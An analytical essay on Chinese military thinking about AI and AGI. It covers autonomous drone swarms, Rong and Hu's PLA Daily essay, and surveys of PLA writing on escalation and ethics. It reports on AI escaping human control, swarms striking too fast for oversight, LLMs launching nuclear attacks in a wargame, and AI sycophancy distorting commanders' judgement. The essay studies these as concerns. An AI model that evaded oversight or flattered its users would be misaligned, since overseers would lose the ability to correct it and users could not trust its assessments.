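In the restructuring stage, the commander approves rules instead of strikes. The drones may attack two types of launcher inside a marked area, must never fire within a kilometre of the village and must keep off the radio north of the river. Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, writing in *PLA Daily* on 8 December 2026, explain how units could then share out the work without a central controller:

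1. Planning software breaks the commander's general intention into tasks with fixed limits, and publishes the list to every unit.
2. Each unit works out what a task would cost, given its own condition, the distance and the danger, and compares the result with the others.
3. The best-placed unit claims the task. If the enemy destroys it, another takes over.
4. Units can change their routes and tactics within their limits. Only a setback that threatens the wider mission triggers a new plan for other units.

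When a launcher appears in the hills, the task would therefore go to a drone six kilometres away with a full charge rather than one three kilometres away with a nearly flat battery. The officer watches and can call off the attack, but no longer has to answer 240 requests.

Zhang, Zhu and Chen also want units to cooperate when the enemy has cut their communications. Before the battle, every unit would receive the same tactical knowledge and the same way of reasoning, so that each should reach much the same conclusion from partial information. The units would also watch one another's movements through optical and infrared sensors. The danger is that drones that reason in the same way will make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all.

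If the enemy does build such a decoy, the restructured swarm will keep wasting missiles on it until engineers notice, retrain the software and load the new version. The contradiction that ends the restructuring stage is vague, but perhaps the most sensible reading is that the enemy changes faster than the army can update its machines.

A swarm in the autonomous stage would update itself during the fight. It might learn from failed attacks that decoys cool faster than real launchers after sunset, spread the lesson to every drone and search differently the next night, all without human approval. The commander would still be on the loop if someone could see what the swarm had learned and stop it in time. If the swarm learned and struck too quickly for that, people would be out of the loop, even if regulations said otherwise.

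Self-learning also weakens control by rules. The rule about attacking only launchers depends on how the drones identify launchers. If they wrongly learn to classify any long lorry parked under trees as one, they will destroy lorries while still following the rule. Sheng, Liang and Song are right that supervision matters more as autonomy grows, but it also becomes harder. One of their safeguards returns the decision to people when the system has low confidence, but a swarm that has learned to misidentify targets may do so with high confidence and not trigger the safeguard.

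### Does the final stage need AGI?

Sheng, Liang and Song never mention AGI. They attribute the autonomy in their last stage to the whole combat system, and they credit present-day AI with separate abilities, such as recognising images, planning routes and generating plans. A system can adapt as a whole even if none of its parts is very clever, as an ant colony does. The imaginary swarm only had to learn to tell real launchers from false ones, which it could do without being able to write a staff paper or negotiate a ceasefire.

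Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), predicted decentralised warfare from even more modest assumptions about AI. In a Chinese journal article on AI and the form of war, they treated the AI of the time as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They still expected it to make combat units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, speed up the OODA loop, and produce networks without a fixed centre at the campaign and tactical levels. They kept the existing term for this kind of war, calling it informatized warfare based on intelligent units. On their account, an army could go a long way towards the restructuring stage without AGI.

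The argument for more general AI rests on two jobs in the later stages. The first is turning a commander's loosely worded intention into a detailed plan. Zhang, Zhu and Chen give this job to a planning engine capable of "deep understanding" and logical reasoning, which sounds like a large language model. General-purpose AI, the milder translation of 通用人工智能, would probably be enough.

Unexpected events are harder for machines to handle. An enemy whose decoys no longer work might move the launchers into a city or offer to surrender, which would raise legal and political questions beyond the scope of a target classifier. A system that had to adapt to such events without help would need something close to a person's breadth of understanding. If people keep responsibility for strategy, risk and ethics, as Sheng, Liang and Song propose, machines can refer these questions to them. The need for AGI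 therefore depends mostly on how much of that responsibility people give up, and much less on the number of uncrewed drones.

Other Chinese accounts of the future differ on this point. According to Kania, Major General Wang Kebin divided China's information revolution into digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. The last of these stages is roughly where the November article begins, and it does not require AGI. Wu Mingxi's book *Intelligent wars* describes a possible future in which the two sides fight through virtual and unmanned systems, which might spare many lives. That future would put fewer soldiers in danger, but it would not require machines that set their own course. Sheng, Liang and Song define their last stage by the system's ability to change itself, so in principle it could arrive while many soldiers are still near the front.

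Li Minghai's 2019 account comes closest to requiring AGI. Li described three kinds of "intelligentized decision". In human-machine decisions, people supply the creativity and computers do the calculation. In "cloud brain" decisions, a network linking dispersed units gathers information, coordinates the units and reconfigures itself after a cyberattack. Narrow systems could do most of this. But in "neural network decisions", Li expected AI to make strategy without people and to deepen its self-awareness. A machine that decided when to start or end a war would need to understand politics, economics and the minds of foreign leaders, which target classifiers could not do even in combination.

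Chinese theorists disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare will break with informatized warfare. Iida attributes this partly to their different expectations of how far and how fast AI will advance. Sheng, Liang and Song do not rely on such a forecast, because the system they describe can reach its final stage whether or not anyone builds AGI. They leave open whether people will still be able to supervise it.

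## What does the PLA newspaper's essay on AGI and war argue?

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 essay in *PLA Daily*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng put the question of supervision directly to military readers. They organise the essay around five larger questions: whether AGI merely improves existing weapons, whether it will end war, whether it is the ultimate deterrent, whether it changes the nature of war and whether it overturns war theory. They leave the deterrence question open and answer the others with a qualified no. The essay is short and often follows one question with another, so readers have to fill in some steps of the argument themselves.

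### The two authors

Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. The essay's English translator, who published the full text with notes on the forum LessWrong, gives further details only about Hu. Hu, a professor and senior engineer who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for Hu's military merit citation, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had passed 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

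In a wargame, officers fight an imaginary war to test their plans. In a computer wargame, software generates the forces and works out what happens when they meet. Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (2023) says China works hard on computer wargaming because it lacks combat experience and hopes simulated forces can partly make up for that. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article by Chang Chih-wei in a Taiwanese navy journal, describes a shift to methods based on data and competing algorithms, with AI decision systems called War Skull (戰顱) and Prophet (先知).

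Hu's best-known work therefore concerns how much of a war a computer can represent, which makes his doubts about AGI worth reading. The translator goes too far in concluding that when Hu writes about AGI, "it is not futurism". Rong and Hu do not refer to any PLA project, experiment or equipment, and they take much of their material on AI from well-known foreign thinkers. Rong is also listed first, so Hu may not have written most of the essay.

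### More than an enabling technology?

Rong and Hu write that many people regard large models and generative AI as merely "enabling" (赋能), meaning that the software makes existing weapons smarter and more efficient but cannot bring about a military revolution. Cyberweapons once raised similar hopes, and Rong and Hu agree that people exaggerated their importance.

They reply that AGI is "entirely different". It would react faster and know more than any person. It would also make autonomous weapons far more intelligent, and swarms of them would be strong in attack and hard to defend against. But they consider it more important that AGI would speed up scientific and technological progress. This is their best argument, because a machine that could do research might improve every kind of weapon, including those it did not operate. A better explosive or battery would be useful even to an army that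 kept AGI away from its launchers. Yet they give the point only one sentence and do not discuss how long it would take to turn a discovery into equipment.

The rest of their reply is weaker. They list what AI already does for armies (autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, decision-making, training and logistics) and write that "enabling" hardly covers it all. But armies analysed intelligence and moved supplies long before AI, and software that helps them do it better is what the sceptics mean by "enabling". We can also learn little about AGI from a list of present uses.

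The word 赋能 has some political significance. As the translator points out, it belongs to the vocabulary of China's digital economy policy, and the government used it in its 2024 work report. Rong and Hu were therefore disputing a way officials like to describe new technology, but the word stayed in use. Sun Bolin, of the Chinese Association of Automation, used it in 2026 to introduce an article on AI as a military tool, and *PLA Daily* printed it in the title of its November 2026 article on intelligent technology and military theory. Sheng, Liang and Song used it that month to name the first of their three stages. Their scheme is compatible with Rong and Hu's essay, since they also expect something larger to follow.

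### Better information, more wars

The idea that AGI might end war starts from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or will. If two rivals each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, at least one must be wrong, because the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If an AGI could convince both that the true odds were 70 to 30, the weaker side would have good reason to make a deal instead of fighting. Rong and Hu report that some scholars therefore expect war to become rarer or disappear.

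Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many miscalculations, but they think that some uncertainty will always remain in war and that not every war comes from a miscalculation. AGI would also create new uncertainty, because it is unpredictable and opaque and nobody has experience of using it. They call this an "artificial intelligence fog", after the "fog of war" associated with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. In the example, each government would probably consult its own AGI, trained on its own secrets. If both systems gave the answer "60 per cent", the leaders would be as wrong as before but more confident. Rong and Hu fear that such overconfidence could lead people into desperate gambles.

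Rong and Hu also argue that AGI could make war more likely. If it favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first. Each side knows that the other has reached the same conclusion, so even defensive preparations look threatening, which is known as a security dilemma. The reasoning is sound if AGI does favour the attacker, but their only support for that is their earlier remark about swarms. Defenders could also use AGI to spot incoming drones or design cheap interceptors, and it is hard to know in advance which side would gain more.

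Rong and Hu's concern about proliferation does not depend on that assumption. They write that AGI, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technologies, would be easy to combine with weapons and start using. They expect countries at different technological levels to send immature AGI weapons into battle. Their evidence is that recent limited wars have already led many small and medium-sized countries to buy large numbers of drones. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a drone is cheap to build, while an AGI might be very expensive to build but cheap to copy. How fast AGI spread would then depend on how well its makers guarded it.

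Some of these fears had appeared in the newspaper before. In May 2020 a contributor to the same Military Forum section (PLA Daily, 2020) described the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what seems safest for itself and all end up less safe. The contributor also expected human supervision to weaken or disappear, and warned that faster decisions would tempt countries to strike first. That argument did not depend on AGI, so Rong and Hu were extending an existing worry to a more capable machine.

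### The deterrence dilemma

Rong and Hu define the ultimate deterrent as one so powerful that nobody can use it, as with nuclear weapons when each side can destroy the other. They ask whether AGI could be another such deterrent. Its speed, decisiveness and lack of empathy might well frighten an enemy. It would also leave governments almost no room to manoeuvre out of a crisis.

The dilemma is about who has the authority to fire. They state it in a few lines, and with the missing steps filled in it runs roughly as follows:

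1. An enemy holds back if it expects an attack to bring a response that it could not bear.
2. Weapons under AGI control make that response more certain, because they act at once and without hesitation.
3. If a person has to approve the shot, the enemy can hope to strike before that person decides, or to frighten them out of deciding. Rong and Hu conclude that the deterrent effect would be much smaller.
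4. If AGI can fire without approval, the deterrent keeps its force, but machines decide who lives and who dies. Rong and Hu ask whether people can really leave that to machines that have no connection to them. They add that large language models launched nuclear attacks in a research wargame, which they misattribute to Cornell University.

They do not choose between the two options, and write only that the question needs deep thought.

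Step 3 is the weakest. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades with people deciding whether to launch, because an attacker has to assume that some of the other side's weapons will survive. A submarine that fires back a day later is still a terrible threat. Withholding firing authority from AGI would weaken deterrence mainly where a late response is useless, such as against an incoming missile.

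Rong and Hu also consider only two arrangements, with people fully in the loop or fully out of it. A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which commanders let software fire at incoming missiles but require human approval for any target with a crew. Yuan Yun and colleagues proposed a similar division in the same newspaper in 2019. It would not remove the dilemma entirely, because people would still make the gravest decisions, on which strategic deterrence depends.

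AGI would make a poor ultimate deterrent by the essay's own definition, which is a weapon that nobody dares to use. The essay describes AGI as easy to use and likely to spread, and predicts that armies will use it before it is ready.

Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, compared this passage with an article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. Zhang and Du are more optimistic than Rong and Hu. They expect AI to strengthen deterrence by helping governments see threats, send signals and decide faster. They also admit that opaque systems would make it hard for rivals to judge each other's real capabilities, and that AI weapons could encourage pre-emption, so they want new arms-control mechanisms. Morris and Gao see a continuing debate within the PLA over AI's strategic role. However,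 the two articles sometimes discuss different kinds of AI. Zhang and Du focus on AI that helps leaders deter an enemy, while the dilemma Rong and Hu describe arises once AI can act for itself.

### Controlling something more intelligent

Rong and Hu then ask what would happen if AGI surpassed people. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most modern AI), who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They also report that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. Here they are discussing AI more capable than the human-level AGI in the editor's note.

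Hinton's remark is a reason to worry about controlling AGI, though it is not strong evidence that control would fail. Generals direct physicists and engineers who may be much cleverer than they are. But law, rank, pay and loyalty bind those experts, and the gap in intelligence between any two people is small. Neither may be true of a machine. Rong and Hu share the worry, asking whether people could truly control a powerful AGI and leaving the question for further reflection.

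Rong and Hu doubt whether people can control AI, but they sound much more certain a few paragraphs later, when they write that it "must remain subject to human control" and that people must "align" it to human values. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Rong and Hu do not propose a method or explain how anyone could meet the requirement if control may be impossible.

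Alignment is also harder to define for a weapon than for an office assistant, because the enemy is human too. A machine designed to respect human life in general might not fight for either side. An army would presumably want a machine aligned with its commanders' aims, but Rong and Hu write only of human values and do not mention the Communist Party, to which the PLA answers.

One of Rong and Hu's two reasons for human control is that people may misuse AI in moments of passion or impulse. The translator found this logic "quite strange", with some justification, because if human impulsiveness is the danger, putting people in charge looks like the wrong remedy. Rong and Hu may have institutional control in mind. It would be harder for an angry officer to misuse an AI weapon if a second officer had to agree and a superior could cancel the order. But that is a reason to restrain the people who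 use AI, and it does not explain why people should be able to overrule the machine.

Their other reason is that people train AI, so it will always have some bias and need oversight. This is the better of the two reasons. The overseers will be biased too, but people who did not build a system can often find faults that its builders missed.

### War without blood

On the nature of war, Rong and Hu ask whether a battle fought only by machines would still count as war. They also ask whether a wargame could settle a conflict before it started. This question is the closest in the essay to Hu's own field, but they do not pursue it. The losing government would have to trust the simulation, and it would have a strong incentive to dispute the software.

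Rong and Hu then discuss machines that persuade people rather than kill them. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that language shapes all human behaviour. They write that a machine with control over language could overturn civilisation even without being conscious, and ask whether people might come to worship it. In their military examples, AGI could form close relationships with people, fake the picture of the battlefield and shape public opinion before a conflict begins. Someone with bad intentions could then control a population's will to fight. They also cite Harari's idea that computers would not need killer robots, because they could get people to pull the trigger. Chinese theorists had already written about attacking the minds of enemy commanders, and Rong and Hu extend the idea to whole societies.

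Rong and Hu conclude that the form of war may change but its essence will not. War will still force an enemy to submit, and it will still cause a lot of "collateral damage", whether or not it is bloody. The editor's note presents war as both violent and coercive, but Rong and Hu firmly defend only the claim that it is coercive. Suppose faked videos convinced a country that its army had collapsed, and its government surrendered. Rong and Hu could apparently call that a war even if nobody had fired a shot, which makes it hard to distinguish war from very successful propaganda.

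The essay argues that the essence of war lies in "human nature" (人性). It says that culture, history, behaviour and values determine human nature and that AI can hardly reproduce it, so people cannot hand over all their ethical and political decisions to AI.

### Can AGI understand war?

Rong and Hu write that people have fed large language models classical works and texts from philosophy, history, politics and economics. They say the models could analyse all the competing scholarly views and also offer their own, "not without originality". Three weeks earlier, a contributor to the same newspaper had argued that AI works within preset algorithmic limits and often lacks originality, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). Both articles defend a human role in war, but Rong and Hu cannot do so on the grounds that AI lacks originality.

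They base it instead on the claim that the science of war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of the practical side. They give no argument for this, and their own account undermines it, because an AGI that gave weapons their intelligence would take part in battles and could learn from them. Sheng, Liang and Song later described software that improves during a war in this way. The PLA's human theorists, meanwhile, have had to rely on simulators because they lack combat experience. The claim also fits badly with the editor's definition of AGI, because a machine that could never grasp the practical side of war would not be on a par with people.

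Some of these problems arise because Rong and Hu are inconsistent about whether large language models already count as AGI. As a result, much of their evidence about AGI is about chatbots and image generators. This includes the nuclear wargame, the faked pictures and the original views on old books. Existing systems may be a fair guide to their successors, but engineers could fix some of their faults, and an AGI could have dangers that no chatbot has. The passages on faster science and on supervising something smarter than people are the most relevant to AGI itself, but Rong and Hu give each only a few lines.

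### "Boldly embrace it"

Rong and Hu end by predicting that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. Their own answers do not support such a large claim, since they also argue that the essence of war will survive and that AGI can improve war theory only somewhat. Chinese writers usually put intelligentization third in this sequence, but Rong and Hu put AGI there. Mayer reports that Guo sees AGI as an extension of intelligentization, which seems a much milder view.

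Rong and Hu advise the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI but stay cautious. It should understand the concept, study it deeply so as not to fall behind, and strengthen oversight to avoid being surprised. Its priorities should be learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it. The translator notes that the Chinese word for this attack, 突袭, is a military term for a sudden strike, so Rong and Hu mean more than a rival reaching AGI first. They do not describe the strike, but judging by the rest of the essay, it might combine a false picture of the battlefield with a swarm that attacks before commanders realise the picture is false.

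The advice to be both bold and cautious is consistent if AGI is coming whatever China does. An army that refused to study AGI could not use it, and might not recognise an attack that relied on it. But Rong and Hu do not explain what to do when boldness and caution conflict. If a new system performed brilliantly in exercises but its engineers could not explain some of its decisions, an army might hold it back out of caution or put it into service for fear of a surprise attack. Rong and Hu do not propose a pause or a treaty, call for a programme to build AGI, or say when it will arrive.

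Ye Chaoyang, the column's editor, leans further towards embracing AGI in the afterword. Ye writes that nobody can halt technological development, and that whoever sees its direction most clearly will be better placed to win. Ye cites Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Ye adds that each time people think they have covered 90 per cent of the journey to stronger and more general AI, they find they may have barely passed 10 per cent. An officer reading this would probably conclude that AGI is very important but still a long way off.

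### Weight, reception and later writing

The essay appeared on page 7, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Xinhua and *Guangming Daily* also carried it online. Lim points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authority. Its publication is therefore good evidence that in January 2025 the PLA allowed officers to discuss losing control of AGI in public. But the essay consists largely of questions, and publishing it did not commit the PLA to any answers. The translator also thinks it wrong to assume that the "uppermost echelons" have no strategic thinking on AGI. The translator may be right, but an essay by two academics cannot show what the leadership believes, even if their university trains senior commanders.

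Few people outside China noticed the essay. Morris and Gao covered its deterrence passage in March 2025 and linked Chinese interest in AGI to the release of OpenAI's o3 model, which Rong and Hu do not mention. Red Dragon 1949, a specialist blog, published a partial translation in January 2026 that the later translator says contains errors.

The translator found no follow-up to the essay, and thinks Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. This is hard to confirm. Lim counted 2,513 articles in *PLA Daily* in 2025 that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, but gives no separate figure for AGI.

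There is other evidence of a practical turn. The next month's newsletter, *PLA Watch #2* (Morris and Gao, 2025), covered *PLA Daily* articles on training people to use new technology, and a test by AMS researchers of eight large language models on 1,557 questions about defence science and technology. The models did well on knowledge of the field but much worse at following new developments and researching particular themes. RAND (2026) found similarly practical aims in PLA-related journals from January 2024 to July 2025, even though the survey was done by its centre on the geopolitics of AGI.

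Military writers were still focused on these matters in 2026. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reported that a *PLA Daily* commentary in April said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. In August, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, urged the PLA in *China Military Science* to gather huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to generate the best plans and automate decisions in real time. An army could do all of this with general-purpose AI.

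Even if the PLA's newspaper has dropped the subject, the PLA may still be thinking about it. Lim treats the newspaper's silence as evidence of what the institution allows itself to state, not of what it has noticed. At least one of Rong and Hu's concerns has also returned in a more modest form, as an alignment problem in software that armies are already adopting. In June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* article warned that AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, could distort assessments and confirm choices that a commander had already made. The article attributed sycophancy to the way developers train models and to feedback from users.

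People's Daily (2026), the Party's civilian newspaper, went further in a February 2026 interview about superintelligence with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that the current alignment method, which uses human feedback to steer a model's training, would very probably fail on a superintelligent system. He hoped that such a system could develop its own moral intuition and empathy, and wanted an effective international body to coordinate governance. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Rong and Hu had advised officers to study AGI so as not to fall behind, while Zeng thought it better to slow down a little and make the technology safe first.

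## Is advanced AI presented as a technical goal or as an ethical problem?

Chinese military writers describe advanced AI in at least four ways, and some use several of them in one article. Mayer gives a narrower description, calling AGI an extension of intelligentization and not an ethical dilemma, which suggests that the Chinese military pays little attention to worries like Zeng Yi's about superintelligence. Most of the military writers address military AI in general, though, and only a few discuss a machine with human abilities.

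### Four descriptions of military AI

Chinese military writing probably describes AI most often as a means of improving existing forces. In January 2025 Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of the Eastern Theater Command's air defence brigade, wrote in *PLA Daily* about "order dispatch", a way of assigning targets that resembles a taxi app. Headquarters posts a live list of targets without deciding in advance which unit will strike. Software estimates the damage that each available weapon would do, and the target goes to the best match. In the translation by Wang and colleagues, the system ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". This lets the army use its existing launchers faster. In October 2025 Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* made a similar case for the whole security system, presenting technological "empowerment" as the key to modernizing it. The Chinese term translated as "empowerment"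 is almost certainly 赋能, which Rong and Hu thought too weak for AGI.

Other writers see AI as a disruptive power that China must seize, and for them the main danger is acquiring it too late. An expert in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, urged the country to "overtake on the bend" in military competition, according to China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*. The phrase comes from racing, where a bend can give a driver a chance to pass. AI could give China that chance because it might make America's lead in older weapons count for less. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which trains the PLA's scientists and engineers, wrote of creating a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

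PLA authors also present AI as an engineering hazard that needs fixing. They worry about hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false; backdoors through which an enemy could enter a system; and "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the software selects for them. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have designed a framework for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are. The June 2026 article on sycophancy called for action against the problem, which Liu (2026) reported as a "severe threat" in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

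Chinese military writers also present advanced AI as a moral problem about who may kill and who answers for it. In 2020 Wu and Qiao warned in *PLA Daily* of an "ethical black hole" in intelligentized warfare (translated in Metcalf 2022, *The PRC considers military AI ethics*). They argued that in older wars people could blame the soldier who operated the weapon, but when a smart weapon goes wrong, its designers, makers, managers, users and supervisors all share the responsibility, and it may end up resting with nobody.

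The ethical problem is easy to confuse with the engineering hazard, because both often start from a weapon that misbehaves. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the weapon never malfunctions. Hallucinations and backdoors would no longer matter, and neither would most of Wu and Qiao's worry about responsibility, which begins with design flaws, program defects and operating errors. But Rong and Hu asked whether people can leave decisions about life and death to machines that have no connection to them, and a reliable weapon would make that question more pressing.

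### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Anyone can find an example of each description, so it matters how often they occur. Two surveys of PLA writing give apparently conflicting answers.

In a RAND study, Wang and colleagues took most of their material from 16 academic journals. They built up the list by snowballing, or using the sources they had to find more. They also went through the journal papers of staff at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, and searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword. They found plenty on kill chains and logistics, but little on four problems that foreign specialists often discuss: uncontrolled AI, escalation, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They also found nothing specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", which is odd because the PLA answers to the Communist Party. They suggest that the PLA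 may assume any AI it uses will be politically reliable.

Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell why these subjects are missing. PLA researchers may not be interested, they may discuss them in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave them to civilians. Some civilians have taken them up. The Defense Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence [Draft for Comments]* (2022) would ban all lethal autonomous weapons, but a civilian draft doesn't show that the PLA has left these subjects to civilians.

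A simpler explanation is that most of the 16 are engineering journals, including *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Communication Countermeasures*. A paper on keeping drones in formation would not normally discuss nuclear escalation in any country. Wang and colleagues compare these journals with foreign writing about the risks of AI, but American journals on missiles and control theory would be a fairer comparison. They also had to rely on abstracts or summaries where the full text was not online, and these may well leave out a danger that the author mentions in the last paragraph.

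In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Koichiro Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in total. More than a third (132) dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI. Their topics included decision-making (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), operations against people's minds (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

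Takagi found that the newspaper's contributors knew the dangers well. They wrote that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions or strike first by mistake, and that fighting could move too fast for political leaders to stop it from escalating. Some objected that AI has no empathy and does not understand the laws of war, so it might kill innocent people indiscriminately. They wanted to keep a person in the loop.

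Contributors disagreed about how capable AI would become. Some thought it could soon outdo most commanders, and cited its scores on the American bar exam and in a biology olympiad. Others held that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity". This disagreement is closer to a discussion of AGI than anything in the RAND study.

According to Takagi, the PLA still relies on AI despite seeing these dangers because its theorists expect new forms of war to make the old problems irrelevant. They compare the situation to London in the early twentieth century, when horse manure covered the streets and nobody could solve the problem until cars replaced the horses. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because cars brought problems of their own, and the new form of war would bring the problem of losing control of weapons.

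Takagi's survey gives counts for the uses of AI but not for the dangers, so a reader can't tell how many articles mentioned loss of control. Takagi also writes that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization, but the Chinese text of Xi's report mentions it.

A third survey, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), helps to explain the difference. It covers more than 50 Chinese academic articles on how AI will affect future warfare, whose authors mostly worked for the PLA or the defence industry. Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, found that in almost every paper that touched on escalation, the writers expected AI to make dangerous spirals harder to control. NUDT experts thought that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain, and other authors feared that unexplained behaviour in AI systems could weaken nuclear command and cause an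 accidental nuclear conflict.

| | Wang and colleagues | Takagi | Bresnick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 16 journals, mostly engineering, and news found by keyword | Every theory article in *PLA Daily* | Academic articles on AI and future war |
| Period | January 2024 to July 2025 | 2023 | Up to September 2024 |
| Size | More than 100 articles | About 370, of which 132 on AI | More than 50 articles |
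| Escalation and loss of control | Little | Acknowledged, but not counted | Widespread concern |

The difference has more to do with whether an author is writing about war or about machines. It can't be that worries appear in the newspaper but not in scholarship, because the writers Bresnick studied were writing in academic publications. The period may also matter, since PLA writing seems to have become more practical after 2024. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Rong and Hu's essay, which covers loss of control, deterrence and proliferation, appeared in the middle of the RAND period in a newspaper that Wang and colleagues searched. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't discuss the essay.

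The surveys may also mean different things by "losing control". Takagi's contributors were mostly thinking of a drone that disobeys its operator, while RAND's phrase "uncontrolled AI agency" suggests a system that pursues aims of its own. Both surveys could be right if military writers discuss disobedient drones a great deal and AI with its own aims hardly at all.

To settle the matter, one team would have to analyze all these sources over the same years, using the same questions, and count the results. It would need separate questions for malfunctioning weapons and for systems with their own aims. If *PLA Daily*'s theory pages mentioned loss of control as often in 2025 as in 2023, the change of period would not explain the gap. If escalation were as absent from American engineering journals as from Chinese ones, the omission would be typical of engineers rather than specific to the PLA.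 Such a count still could not cover classified journals.

### What the PLA's ethicists write

When Metcalf reviewed the subject in 2022, the PLA had no public policy on the ethics of military AI. Metcalf, who teaches at the University of Virginia, thinks PLA authors avoid recommending one because policy is for the Party to decide. Instead they summarise the worries of foreign scholars, which lets them raise a concern without adopting it. This may help explain why Rong and Hu relied so heavily on Hinton, Harari and Blainey. But this reading is risky, because an author may summarise foreign research without intending to raise a concern.

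A 2021 study of lethal autonomous weapons by two NUDT researchers, Zhang and Yang, fits Metcalf's description. The PLA paid for it, and every work it cites comes from outside China. Zhang and Yang discuss whether an algorithm can make the distinctions that killing requires, how to weigh military need against harm to bystanders, and what happens to responsibility when no person decides to kill. They conclude that the best weapon system at present combines people's safe and stable judgement with the advantages of automation. This answers a moral question on technical grounds, because if people stay in the system only while their judgement is safer, a machine with safer judgement would remove the reason for keeping them.

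Another contributor to *PLA Daily*, Hong, put the moral case more firmly in a published debate that year. Hong's opponent, Liang, expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", because fighting from a distance weakens moral restraint and makes it easier to start a war. Hong cited civilians killed by American drones, but those drones had human operators who already held the right to fire, so the example supports the worry about distance better than the demand for human control. The newspaper did not choose a winner and told readers to keep working on the problem.

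In 2019, specialists at the AMS listed the ethical issues of military AI in an operations research journal. They asked who would be accountable if an intelligent weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also warned that "a super intelligence that can evolve itself" might control society or enslave humanity. PLA researchers had therefore called loss of control over superintelligence an ethical issue more than five years before Rong and Hu's essay. The list also includes leaks of soldiers' personal data through commercial AI systems, so the specialists seem to have used "ethical" for almost any serious risk.

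Metcalf argues that PLA ethics is really about obedience to the Party. The PLA's general writing on military ethics supports this, since it treats ethics as political and good conduct as the result of following the Party's guidance. On this view, an autonomous weapon is an ethical problem because it might escape the Party's command. But none of the articles on AI that Metcalf reviewed mentions the Party. Metcalf suggests that its role is assumed. Another possible explanation is that these authors took their argument for human control from the Western ethicists they cite. In War on the Rocks, Lim likewise found *PLA Daily*'s case for human commanders to be professional rather than political.

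Newer research supports Metcalf's reading of the literature as a whole. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps official, military and academic sources and identifies three principles in the Chinese debate: Party-led human control, ethics that start from national sovereignty instead of universal rules, and deliberate ambiguity, which lets China cooperate abroad without limiting its options on security. The paper finds an active debate about ethics, which is hard to reconcile with Mayer's sentence if that sentence applies to Chinese military writing in general.

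Zhang (2024) makes a different kind of moral argument in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, translated from the naval newspaper *People's Navy*. Zhang rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. Zhang writes that AI can disrupt the form of war and will completely change a model of command centred on people, but can't change the essence of war, which is "the politics of bloodshed". Rong and Hu also thought the essence of war would stay the same, but they allowed for war without bloodshed.

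For Zhang Long, the moral question is which side's cause is just. Zhang considers a war for national independence or against oppression just, and holds that the soldiers and ordinary people who take part still decide its outcome. Zhang accepts that AI may lower the threshold for war, but judging a war by its cause gives little basis for judging the weapons used in it. An officer who is sure of fighting a just war could read the passage and see no moral objection to letting a swarm choose its own targets.

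### Ethics as criticism of the United States

In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to pursue AI "for use in weapons", according to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025). The next day Junzhengping Studio, an official PLA account on the Chinese platform WeChat, published a short attack on the decision, translated in Geopolitechs' *Google's Removal of the "AI Weapons Ban" Is an Extremely Dangerous Signal*. Junzhengping Studio warned of "immeasurable risks to the world", declared that technology should serve humanity, and advised Americans not to open Pandora's box out of "a desire for dominance".

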